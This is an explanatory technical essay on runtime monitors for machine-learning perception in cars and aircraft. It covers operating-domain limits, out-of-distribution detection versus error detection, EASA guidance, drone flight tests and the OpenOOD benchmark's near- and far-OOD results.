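The drone made twelve flights, and six of them broke at least one of the model's limits on purpose. One was at 80 m, for example, and two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The team then labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images, chosen at random, and compared the model's results on all of them with its results on those within the limits:

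| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of people found) |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images within the limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

This is good evidence that simple limits chosen by people can separate conditions in which a model works fairly well from those in which it works badly. The overall recall is an average over both groups, so the recall outside the limits must have been below 0.51. That makes the worst-case assumption of Kläs and colleagues look less extreme, although the model did not necessarily fail every time.

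The size of the improvement depends heavily on the flight plan. Half of the flights broke the limits, some by a wide margin. An air taxi that rarely left them would gain much less from a monitor. The team also removed the images after the flights and had not connected the monitor to the autopilot. They do not report how often the monitor failed to detect that the drone had left the limits. The tests therefore show what a working monitor could achieve, but they do not provide a value for $d$.

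Even within the limits, the model missed 13% of the people. A monitor that checks altitude and speed cannot reduce that figure, because both are within range when these misses occur. In a numerical argument like the one for stop signs, an in-scope failure rate that high would matter far more than any plausible value of $o$ or $d$. The system might do better over a whole landing than on a single image because, as Torens and colleagues point out, an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine the scene several times.

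### What European aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators are moving towards requiring monitors of this kind. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. One objective in the paper is that a system should be able to monitor whether its inputs lie within the ODD boundaries for which its performance is guaranteed, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".

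The second part goes beyond fixed limits. Suppose most of a model's training images come from a height of about 40 m and very few from 21 m. An aircraft that flies only at 21 m stays within the permitted range, but its heights no longer match the training distribution. Another EASA objective, which Torens and colleagues quote, lists ODD monitoring and out-of-distribution detection as separate items that a developer's requirements should include.

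EASA does not set a minimum detection rate in its monitoring objectives, but it does ask developers to record what the monitors report. It also wants developers to use operational data to assess safety continuously, for example by checking whether inputs have drifted from the original assumptions about the ODD. These records could help a developer replace an expert's guess at $o$ with observations, at least for the limits that sensors can measure.

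EASA does not offer monitoring as a substitute for test coverage. Its guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD and prove that no critical gaps remain (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*). A representative sample like the one in the stop-sign example would not be enough, because it can leave out rare kinds of input as long as they add little to the overall failure rate.

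EASA says that Issue 2 is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, summarise the guidance as mandatory supervision of environmental conditions and a check that operating conditions match the training distribution. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and a June 2026 proposal for Issue 03 of the concept paper. The comment period for Issue 03 ended on 12 August 2026, according to EASA's announcement, so the final objectives may differ from those of Issue 2.

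### Human limits and the model's limits

Measurable limits describe the world in terms useful to people, but the model may divide it up quite differently. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP 2024 conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too heavily on a human description of the operating domain leads to false confidence.

Ryan and McDermid start from how engineers handle physical components. An engineer can design a part for a certain temperature range and use a thermometer to detect when conditions leave that range. A human operator also understands the operating conditions much as the designer does and can step in when they change. They argue that neither safeguard applies to a machine-learning model, which receives arrays of numbers and has no understanding of its surroundings. Fog is difficult for people but may not be equally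 difficult for a model, and a scene that people find easy may be difficult for it.

Their example is a piece of street art that YOLOv5, the network family used in SMIRK, identified as a bus. Limits on position, weather and daylight would not have flagged the image. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of where she was heading.

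These two cases are striking, but they don't show how often limits chosen by people go wrong. In the DLR flights, limits on height, speed and camera angle did track the model's errors, which is some evidence that people can choose limits well. Those limits may have been unusually easy to choose, since each quantity has an obvious effect on how a person looks from the air and the engineers knew which heights the training images came from.

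The last of these flights, however, illustrates the objection. The team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a damaged or blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with its camera pointing straight down, so its height, speed and camera angle were all within the model's limits. A monitor that checked only those readings would have accepted the blurred images.

The DLR system has a second monitor that examines the images themselves. It computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and proportion of pixels that lie on edges. The engineers chose these properties after interviewing perception experts. The monitor can detect unusual images by comparing each property with its distribution in the training images, or by combining all four using the Mahalanobis distance.

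Brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same on the blurred flight as on other flights, and only the edge measure clearly differed. Its highest value among the blurred images was 0.01 and its lowest among the comparison images was 0.1, so any threshold between the two would have separated the two sets perfectly. This was a single, severe kind of blur, and Torens and colleagues conclude only that detecting blur in this way might be feasible. Without the edge measure, the monitor would have had little evidence of the blur. Hand-picked image properties therefore have some of the same weakness as limits on altitude or position, because somebody has to think of the right property to measure.

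Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers use the human description of the domain to build the model, probe it to find where it actually works, and then design monitors around the gaps. Engineers would retrain the model only when a gap was dangerous and no other remedy would be more effective. If this worked, the monitors would be better targeted, but Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible it is. Engineers would have to translate the model's internal representation into something a safety analyst could use, and they might have to repeat the work whenever retraining changed the gaps.

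A more immediate answer is to combine the two kinds of monitor. The DLR design uses a safety switch that treats the model's output as trustworthy only if the flight readings are within their limits and the image monitor does not flag the image as out of distribution. Kläs and colleagues' approach also allows this combination. Checks on position or altitude can contribute to $d$ in the safety calculation, while a learned detector runs alongside them without contributing a number and may catch a strange mural or an unfamiliar sign.

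A learned detector affects the safety case even if the case takes no credit for what it catches, because it adds false alarms. If the flight monitor falsely rejected 1% of acceptable images and the image monitor 5%, the safety switch could reject up to 6% of acceptable images. Torens and colleagues describe the threshold for their image monitor as a trade-off, since stricter filtering should improve the model's results but makes the person detector unavailable more often.

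The bound leaves out these false alarms because it treats every flagged input as safe. That simplification may be reasonable for a car that can slow down or ask the driver to look, but not for SMIRK, where an alarm cancels braking. A developer therefore has to show that the system can tolerate a learned detector's false alarms before adding the detector as an extra safeguard.

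## The case for detecting the model's errors instead of novel inputs

Both approaches so far judge a learned detector by whether it notices unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is the wrong test. A runtime monitor is meant to stop wrong outputs from causing harm, and the novelty of an input is only a proxy for whether the output is wrong. They would judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it rejects and how many correct outputs it rejects.

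An alarm can pass one test and fail the other. When SMIRK's autoencoder flagged the construction worker, it succeeded at detecting novelty but rejected an input that the model had recognised correctly.

### The model's scope

Let $f$ be the model and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for an input $x$. Guérin and colleagues define the model's scope as the set of inputs that it answers correctly:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

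Inputs outside $D_f$, the set of inputs the model gets right, are out-of-model-scope. (Kläs and colleagues use "scope" differently, for the intended conditions of use, such as German streets.) An ideal error monitor accepts every input in $D_f$ and rejects the rest, whereas an ideal OOD detector accepts every input from the distribution that produced the training data and rejects the rest, whether or not the model is right.

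The ideal error monitor therefore depends on the model. If a developer replaces the network with one that makes different mistakes, the ideal error monitor changes, whereas the ideal OOD detector changes only if the training data change.

A perfect OOD detector differs from a perfect error detector in two ways. It rejects novel inputs that the model would answer correctly, which only makes the system less available. It also accepts familiar inputs that the model answers wrongly, sometimes with high confidence. For example, one network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. When the novel inputs belong to classes that the model has no label for, the model can't answer them correctly, so only the second difference remains.

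It is also hard to say where novelty begins. The same network correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary test photographs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the photographs by factors of two, three and four, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The images could become OOD at any of these steps.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject altered images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results on a benchmark that counts altered images as in-distribution, so the detector should accept them and the model should classify them correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should reject images altered so severely that the task becomes ill-posed, but concedes that there is no universal boundary. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical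 Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and redefines it by whether engineers can rely on the model's predictions. Guérin and colleagues take a similar position.

Scoring monitors on how well they detect the model's errors avoids most of this dispute, since an evaluator only has to compare the model's answers with the labels. But those labels aren't available in operation, so an error monitor still has to infer mistakes from indirect signs, often using the same scores as an OOD detector.

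### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how good a proxy novelty is for a model's errors. They used three standard image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of novel images. Three sets contained new classes of object, three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to make the model fail. Testing the 27 pairings with two network architectures gave 54 scenarios.

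The researchers knew which images were novel, so they could simulate a detector that rejected every novel image and accepted every familiar one. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, this perfect novelty detector caught a median of just under 93% of the model's errors, missing only those on familiar images. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

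The accuracies for the brightened photographs show how this happens. Suppose a test contains 10,000 photographs and a copy of each, brightened by a factor of three. The network makes about 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the copies. A perfect OOD detector rejects every copy, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but it also discards 5,520 correct answers.

Half of the images in that test are novel, which would be extraordinary on a road. Let $n$ be the share of inputs that are novel, and let $e_N$ and $e_F$ be the model's error rates on novel and familiar inputs. A perfect OOD detector then catches

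$$\frac{n\,e_N}{n\,e_N + (1-n)\,e_F}$$

of the model's errors. Suppose 0.1% of inputs are novel and the model gets all of them wrong, along with 1% of the familiar ones. Per million inputs, it makes 1,000 errors on novel inputs and 9,990 on familiar ones. The perfect detector catches 1,000 of 10,990, or about 9%.

The result is just as sensitive to the model's error rate on familiar inputs. If that rate were only 0.01%, the same detector would catch about 91% of the model's errors. The median of 93% therefore reflects the mix of images in the benchmark, and a developer can't assume it for a deployed system. Novelty is a good proxy for error only when the model is very reliable on familiar inputs or when novel inputs are common.

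### Choosing between real monitors

Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors, scoring each on how well it detected novel inputs and then on how well it detected the model's errors. Four used the softmax or energy score, with or without a technique that limits unusually high activations. The fifth used the Mahalanobis distance. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the activations that training images produce and rejects any input whose activations fall outside them.

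The monitors ranked differently depending on whether they were scored on catching the model's errors or on catching novel images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much on novel images. A developer who chose a monitor from a novelty benchmark could therefore pass over the one that would catch the most errors.

More recent results for the energy score are similar. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it let through fewer novel house numbers than the softmax score did. But in Kalita and Singh's *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), it was worse at separating correct from incorrect answers on familiar images. Across 16 classifiers, its average AUROC was 0.784, compared with 0.876 for the softmax score. Kalita and Singh attribute the energy score's weakness to the way they trained the classifiers'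 final layers, so the gap may be smaller for other networks.

Larger benchmarks also favour the softmax score for detecting errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that it performed best overall across several causes of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced method consistently beat it, and that methods that were good at OOD detection were not reliably good at detecting misclassifications. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue conversely that many supposed novelty detectors really measure uncertainty. These criticisms are compatible, and both count against treating novelty and error as interchangeable.

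### The reply that testing already counts familiar errors

Supporters of runtime detection have a good reply to the 9% figure. They argue that the detector only has to handle inputs unlike those in the tests. The 9,990 errors that the perfect detector missed reflect the same 1% error rate that a held-out test would have measured. If the system can tolerate that rate, those errors are already within its safety target. Otherwise, the developer needs a better model, which an OOD detector isn't meant to provide.

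Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign bound divides the risk in the same way. The detection claim only requires novelty detection to be enough for the inputs the tests left out, so it can hold even though Guérin and colleagues are right that detecting novelty is not enough to make a system safe.

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues explain that scoring a monitor on how well it detects novel inputs treats the model as trustworthy on all familiar data and unusable on all novel data. They conclude that such scoring seems unable to handle a model that is imperfect on familiar data. That conclusion is too strong for a safety case, which can add a measured error rate on familiar inputs to an estimate for novel ones.

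Scoring a monitor on how well it detects the model's errors has a weakness. If every error counts equally, reading a 30 km/h limit as 20 km/h affects the score as much as reading a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit. A developer would have to weight the errors by the harm they could cause, whether the car's monitor detects errors or novel inputs.

The reply is weaker for rare subgroups. Suppose wheelchair users make up one in 10,000 pedestrians in both the training data and a test set of 100,000 images, and the model misses all of them. The test set would contain about ten wheelchair users, probably too few to affect the verdict in a test like the one for stop signs. A perfect OOD detector would accept these images too, because they come from the same distribution as the training data.

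The test counted these errors and the total is low, so the average risk is acceptable. But the model misses every wheelchair user who crosses the road. A developer who has to show that no critical gaps remain, as EASA's guidelines require, could not accept this. A real detector might flag some wheelchair users because it has few examples of them, but the detection claim gives no reason to expect that.

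A developer could test the subgroup separately. Showing with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users would take about 300 images of them with no misses. A random sample would need about three million pedestrians to include that many. The developer could collect the images deliberately, but only after thinking of wheelchair users, and a detector was supposed to remove the need to list such subgroups in advance.

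Kalita and Singh provide some evidence that imbalance can cause problems of this kind. In their retinal scans, 47% of the training images showed healthy eyes, while two of the three diseases made up 10.5% and 8%. The test set contained all four classes in equal numbers. The seven networks' accuracy ranged from 57% to 66%. The softmax score also separated right from wrong answers less well, with an average AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.88 or more on the other three image collections.

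Many of the wrong answers on the scans also stayed the same when the image was slightly altered, for example by blurring, so they looked dependable. Kalita and Singh attribute part of this to the change in class proportions. When they corrected for it, the gap between the networks' accuracy and the apparent stability of their answers shrank by about 40%. They also reproduced the pattern by creating a similar imbalance in ordinary photographs. The rarest class made up 8% of the training images, so this is only weak evidence about a subgroup that makes up one in 10,000.

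### Monitors built to find errors

An error monitor could in principle protect the wheelchair user, because it is supposed to react to a wrong answer whatever the cause. But a model can give wrong answers with high confidence on familiar inputs. In one of Kalita and Singh's analyses, about 600 images per run received a softmax score of at least 0.90, and the model was wrong on about 15 of them. A monitor that accepted every answer with such a score would miss all of these errors.

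A developer can at least measure how many errors get past the monitor on familiar data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used 1,000 labelled images to choose a threshold that kept the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, with 95% confidence. On 10,000 further images, the monitor accepted 85% of the answers, and 2.05% of those were wrong. The monitor met the target but still accepted about a quarter of the model's 708 errors. The result comes from a single training run on one collection of photographs, and the guarantee applies only if future images come from the same source.

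Guérin and colleagues suggest an easy improvement, removing the training images that the model gets wrong before fitting the monitor. Developers usually leave them in, so the monitor learns to treat those errors as normal. Removing them raised the average share of errors caught by a simplified Outside-the-Box monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

A more ambitious option is to train a second model to recognise dangerous conditions. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier of German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on clean images. They applied five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images, which gave 25 degraded versions of the test set, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each version.

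They then sorted the 25 versions into three risk levels. The car could drive normally if accuracy was above 70%, should limit its speed if accuracy was between 40% and 70%, and should stop or hand over to a person if accuracy was below 40%. They trained a neural network to predict the risk level from the image alone, and it was right 92% of the time. Always predicting normal operation would have been right about 60% of the time, because 15 of the 25 versions were in that level.

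This monitor fits the safety argument better than a plain novelty detector because it ignores haze that the classifier can handle. But it doesn't predict whether a particular answer is wrong. Every image in a version gets the same label, so if the classifier is 75% accurate at some level of haze, the monitor should call all those images normal, including the quarter that the classifier gets wrong.

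The 92% is also probably optimistic. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so the test set contained levels of haze and blur that were also in the training set, and often the same signs at a different level. They did not test the monitor on a type of degradation missing from its training, such as snow on the sign. Someone has to think of the relevant degradations first, much as someone had to think of the edge measure in the DLR system.

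### Error monitors on unfamiliar images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested an error monitor on ordinary and degraded images. The co-authors include Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, who here treat novelty and error detection as complementary. The monitored model, a small version of YOLOv5, has to find the runway in an image from an aircraft about to land. It was trained on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others.

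The team built three monitors and ran them in sequence. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain (ODD). The second is an OOD monitor that measures the same four image properties as the DLR image monitor and rejects images with unusual values. The third is an error monitor that draws boxes around the network's final-layer values for correct detections and rejects detections that fall outside them. Dario and colleagues classify any monitor that uses the network's internal values or outputs as an error monitor, so the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores would count too.

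The model was wrong on 20% of the ordinary test images. The three monitors together caught about half of these errors but also rejected 39% of the images the model got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with this many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use.

They then degraded the images in five ways, at three levels of severity. The table gives results for the ordinary images and for the most severe level of each degradation, with their figures converted into shares of the wrong and the correct answers.

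| Images | Model wrong | Error monitor: wrong answers rejected | Error monitor: correct answers rejected | OOD monitor: wrong answers rejected | OOD monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 19% |
| Fog | 29% | 27% | 13% | 96% | 94% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 20% | 18% | 70% | 73% |
| Brightness | 61% | 34% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 21% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
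| Gaussian noise | 82% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

On ordinary images, the OOD monitor rejected wrong and correct answers at almost the same rate, so its alarms were a poor indication of whether the model was wrong. The error monitor caught the same share of errors with fewer than half as many false alarms. For familiar inputs, this supports Guérin and colleagues' argument for detecting errors instead of novelty.

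The advantage disappeared under the worst degradations. Under heavy noise, the error monitor rejected only 6% of the wrong answers but 46% of the correct ones, so the model was more likely to be right when the monitor raised an alarm than when it did not. One possible reason is that the monitor checks the runways that the network has detected. If noise prevents the network from finding any runway, the monitor may have nothing to check, just as SMIRK's autoencoder never examines a pedestrian whom YOLOv5 has missed.

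Fog and brightness were less damaging. The monitor caught a larger share of errors than on ordinary images, though it also raised more false alarms. An error monitor may therefore remain partly useful on novel inputs, but a developer can't assume it will perform as well as it does on familiar ones. Kalita and Singh found a similar problem with a monitor that checks whether the answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. It improved error detection on noisy photographs, but not on kinds of degradation it had not been fitted to.

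The OOD monitor caught every error under heavy noise, defocus blur and brightness, but only by rejecting every image. This may be reasonable for noise, where the model was wrong 82% of the time. In fog, the model was right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections because they expect such conditions to be rare.

They recommend using the OOD monitor first, to remove clearly abnormal images, and then the error monitor, to check the rest. The error monitor then only has to handle the novel inputs that the OOD monitor lets through. At the mildest level of frosted blur, the OOD monitor let through about four-fifths of the model's errors. The error monitor caught some of these, but about two-thirds of all the model's errors still got past both monitors.

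## Do detectors catch novel inputs that resemble the training data?

The OOD monitor missed most of the model's errors at the mildest level of blur, probably because a slightly blurred runway looks much like a clear one. Unfamiliar objects can resemble familiar ones just as closely, as the children in SMIRK's tests did.

Researchers call novel inputs that resemble the training data near-OOD, and inputs that plainly differ from it far-OOD. Much of the dispute about detectors concerns near-OOD inputs, because an unfamiliar hazard on the road often looks almost ordinary, for example a wheelchair user, a worker crouching beside a manhole or a grey pipe lying on grey asphalt. In the earlier risk calculation, about seven inputs per million still caused harm when the detector missed 5% of the harmful inputs. If it missed half of them, 51 per million would cause harm.

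### How the OpenOOD benchmark separates near from far

Most of the recent evidence comes from OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark that fixes which images count as familiar, near-OOD and far-OOD. In its main version, the familiar images come from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. The novel images come from five other sets:

| Set | Group | Images | Contents |
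|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 49,000 | Classes from a larger edition of ImageNet, chosen because they are close in meaning to the familiar ones |
| NINCO | Near | 5,878 | Photographs that people checked by hand to exclude familiar objects |
| iNaturalist | Far | 10,000 | Plants of species that ImageNet-1k does not include |
| Textures | Far | 5,640 | Surfaces and patterns, usually without a whole object |
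| OpenImage-O | Far | 17,632 | Varied photographs of objects outside the familiar classes |

The usual measure is FPR95, which is the detector's miss rate if every novel image should trigger an alarm. All five sets test for new kinds of objects or patterns, not for fog or darkness.

### Miss rates on near-OOD and far-OOD images

*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compared eleven detectors on eleven networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Averaged over the networks, the softmax score missed 73% of near-OOD images and 54% of far-OOD images. The best detector, VarRatio, missed 60% and 29%.

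VarRatio extends the Mahalanobis score. It uses the distance $d_c(x)$ from an image to each familiar class $c$, and combines the smallest distance with the variance of all the distances:

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c d_c(x).$$

Suppose two images are both at distance 6 from their nearest class. The first is at distances 14 and 16 from the two other classes, and the second is at 7 and 8. The nearest distance alone doesn't distinguish the images. But the variance of the three distances is about 18.7 for the first image and 0.67 for the second, so the second gets a much higher novelty score, because it does not clearly belong to any one class.

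The averages conceal large differences between networks. These are some of Lee and Kang's miss rates:

| Network and score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, softmax | 85% | 73% | 51% | 61% | 60% |
| ViT-B/16, VarRatio | 69% | 52% | 11% | 56% | 39% |
| ResNet-50 (V1), VarRatio | 85% | 68% | 25% | 5% | 37% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, softmax | 62% | 45% | 11% | 49% | 26% |
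| ConvNeXtV2-B, VarRatio | 49% | 25% | 1% | 29% | 9% |

ConvNeXtV2-B with VarRatio had the lowest miss rate of any pairing of model and detector on both near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. It caught 99% of the iNaturalist plants but only about half of SSB-hard, even though its AUROC there was 0.87. The near and far labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. On ViT-B/16, for example, VarRatio missed more of the far-OOD textures than of the near-OOD NINCO images.

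In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) report that the softmax score with ViT-B/16 has an FPR95 of 81.85% on near-OOD images and 51.69% on far-OOD images. These are probably false-alarm rates, although they look like miss rates. Shin and Kim also tested the softmax score on SSB-hard with the same ResNet-50 as Lee and Kang. The two AUROCs are almost identical, at 72.09% and 72.08%, but Shin and Kim report an FPR95 of 74.48%, while Lee and Kang report 85.04%. The most likely explanation is that the two teams treat opposite classes as positive.

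If that reading is right, a detector set to catch 95% of near-OOD images with ViT-B/16 would also reject about 82% of in-distribution images. For a car checking ten in-distribution images per second, that would mean about eight false alarms per second.

Shin and Kim propose an extra signal, PLUS, for inputs that resemble one familiar class. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image's features using a few directions from a large set. For each class, they pick the 16 directions that its training images activate most. When the classifier predicts a class, PLUS measures how unusual the image is for that class along those 16 directions. It then puts this measure and an existing detector's score on a common scale, and adds the measure to the score at half weight.

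Adding the PLUS signal improved near-OOD AUROC in all 126 pairings of 18 detectors with seven networks. The choice of directions mattered, since Shin and Kim found no gain when they tried 16 random directions with a strong Mahalanobis-type detector. For the softmax score on ViT-B/16, PLUS lowered the near-OOD FPR95 from 81.85% to 68.82%. The lowest near-OOD FPR95 in their paper was 52.62%, achieved on ConvNeXt-B by adding PLUS to a score based on the spread of the class probabilities. If this figure is a false-alarm rate, even that combination would reject more than half of familiar images to catch 95% of near-OOD ones.

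A detector that does well on one network may do poorly on another. In Lee and Kang's tests, the energy score's average AUROC ranged from 0.525, close to chance, to 0.904. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) found the same inconsistency across five combinations of network and training data, and concluded that no single method of this kind is reliably the best. They also point out that detectors based only on a classifier's outputs cannot catch near-OOD images that the classifier labels confidently.

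In the stop-sign calculation by Kläs and colleagues, a learned detector had to catch at least 60% of the inputs that the GPS check missed when one input in 100 came from outside the intended scope. The best pairing in Lee and Kang's tests caught 75% of NINCO and 51% of SSB-hard. Whether it would meet the 60% requirement depends on which of the two sets a redesigned German stop sign resembles more, and the benchmark provides no way to determine this.

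### Detecting novelty or recognising the dataset

A detector may also score well on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with novelty. Some detectors learn from both familiar and novel images. Researchers usually fit such a detector on one half of a novel dataset and test it on the other half. This catches a detector that has memorised individual images, but one that has learned to recognise the dataset can still pass.

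Lee and Kang measured the difference by changing the data used to fit the detector. In one condition, they followed the usual procedure. In the other, they fitted the detector on all but one of the novel datasets and tested it on the one left out. The table shows the results for a simple linear rule applied to the network's features. VarRatio, which uses no novel examples, serves as a reference. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

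| Detector and test | Missed, ImageNet | Missed, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, half of the same novel dataset used for fitting | 5% | 26% |
| Linear rule, whole novel dataset held out | 35% | 80% |
| VarRatio, no novel examples | 42% | 73% |

On ImageNet, the linear rule still missed somewhat fewer novel images than VarRatio, but seven times as many as the usual check suggested. AUROC fell most on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, where it dropped 15 points, so the usual check was most misleading there. On CIFAR-100, learning from novel examples made the detector worse.

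Lee and Kang traced much of the effect to detectors learning which familiar classes the novel images lie near. A detector might learn that the images in one novel dataset tend to lie near the flower classes. To test this, they gave one detector each image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, holding out the dataset lowered AUROC by 8.3 points for the detector with unsorted distances and by 3.1 points for the one with sorted distances.

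They also derived a formula for the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image in a novel dataset, measured in the network's features. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $\Delta$ and the average displacement of the other novel datasets. The separation that a linear detector loses when it has never seen the dataset is

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

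If all novel datasets lay in the same direction from the familiar images, $\theta$ would be zero and the detector would lose none of its separation. At 60 degrees it would lose half. Detectors that could not identify which class was near had an average cosine of 0.91, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 9%. Those that could had an average cosine of 0.42, or a loss of roughly 58%. The rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured losses was 0.97.

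A developer could make the same mistake by fitting a detector on images of tyres and boxes in the road, then testing it on other images of tyres and boxes. Fitting it on more kinds of object should help. The loss shrank as Lee and Kang fitted detectors on more datasets, and it was still shrinking when they had no more datasets to add.

This problem does not affect the miss rates given earlier for the softmax score and VarRatio, because neither learns from novel images. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set also did not inflate results on average. This is consistent with SMIRK, where a threshold chosen using cylinders also worked for cones and pyramids.

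### Contaminated near-OOD sets

Mistakes in building a near-OOD set can distort the results in either direction. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found some widely used novel sets in which more than half of the images showed objects from familiar classes. Such images make detectors look worse than they are. If 20% of the "novel" images showed familiar objects, a perfect detector that accepted 95% of familiar images would still appear to miss 19% of the set. Those researchers built NINCO by hand to avoid this problem, so its miss rates are easier to trust.

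Balachandran, an independent researcher, found a different error in a test on scanned documents. The test treated memos as novel, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's familiar data included them. Because the detector correctly scored memos as familiar, its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. When Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the models and repeated the test, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

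He turned this contradiction into a test for similar leaks. The test trains a simple classifier on labelled examples to separate the supposedly novel class from the familiar ones, and also runs detectors that have seen only familiar data. If the classifier separates the groups almost perfectly but the best detector has an AUROC below 0.65, the novel class may have leaked into the detector's familiar data.

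The test found 18 of 20 leaks that Balachandran had planted and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. He then applied it to 24 standard pairings of familiar and novel data, and it flagged only one, which pairs familiar images from CIFAR-100 with novel ones from the closely related CIFAR-10. He attributes that flag to the difficulty of the task. So there is no sign that this kind of leak explains poor near-OOD results in general.

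His corrected tests suggest another explanation, which is that the information needed to recognise novel inputs was often present, but a developer would have needed examples of the novel class to find it. In 19 clean settings, a classifier trained with labelled novel examples could separate novel from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, using measurements of how the network responds when parts of it are switched off. No detector without those examples performed as well.

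### Large pretrained networks and vision-language models

Supporters of runtime detection can reply that training on 1,000 classes is too narrow, and that a network trained on far more images should be better at telling similar things apart, including things outside its current task.

Lee and Kang's results give this reply some support. They tested the ordinary version of ViT-B/16 and a version called SWAG, which was trained on billions of photographs with hashtags before its ImageNet training. With VarRatio, the larger training set reduced misses from 69% to 63% on SSB-hard and from 52% to 37% on NINCO. ConvNeXtV2-B, the best network in their comparison, was also trained on a larger collection, ImageNet-21k. Every network without such extra training missed at least 68% of SSB-hard and 52% of NINCO.

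The classes in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXtV2-B was therefore probably trained on labelled images of many of the "novel" objects before it was trained on the 1,000 familiar classes, and VarRatio still missed 49% of them. On a road, broad pretraining would help with objects that are rare in driving data but common elsewhere, such as sofas. It would help less with a type of vehicle that did not exist when the network was trained.

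Vision-language models go further by learning from images and text together. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It converts an image and a phrase into vectors and measures their similarity, so a developer can build a classifier by writing down the names of the classes. A simple detector then applies the softmax function to the similarities and flags the image if no class name gets a high score.

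A developer can make the detector much more sensitive by also supplying names for novel classes. Let $s_j$ be the similarity between the image and name $j$, $N$ the set of novel names and $\tau$ a scaling constant. The probability that the image belongs to a novel class is then

$$p_{\text{novel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in N} e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{all } j} e^{s_j/\tau}} .$$

Suppose the familiar names are "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the camera records someone on a mobility scooter. The image's similarities to the two names are 0.28 and 0.22, and $\tau$ is 0.01. With only these names, the detector assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 99.8% and raises no alarm. If the developer adds "person on a mobility scooter" and its similarity is 0.30, the probability of a novel class becomes 88%.

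The improvement comes entirely from knowing what to look for. Naming an object takes much less work than collecting test images of it, so this could still be useful in a safety case. But a developer who can name mobility scooters could also have tested the car on them.

Some methods take a large general vocabulary and keep the words least similar to the familiar classes, so nobody has to name the hazards. This should work well for far-OOD inputs but is less promising for near-OOD ones. For example, the selection might discard "mobility scooter" because it is close in meaning to familiar road users.

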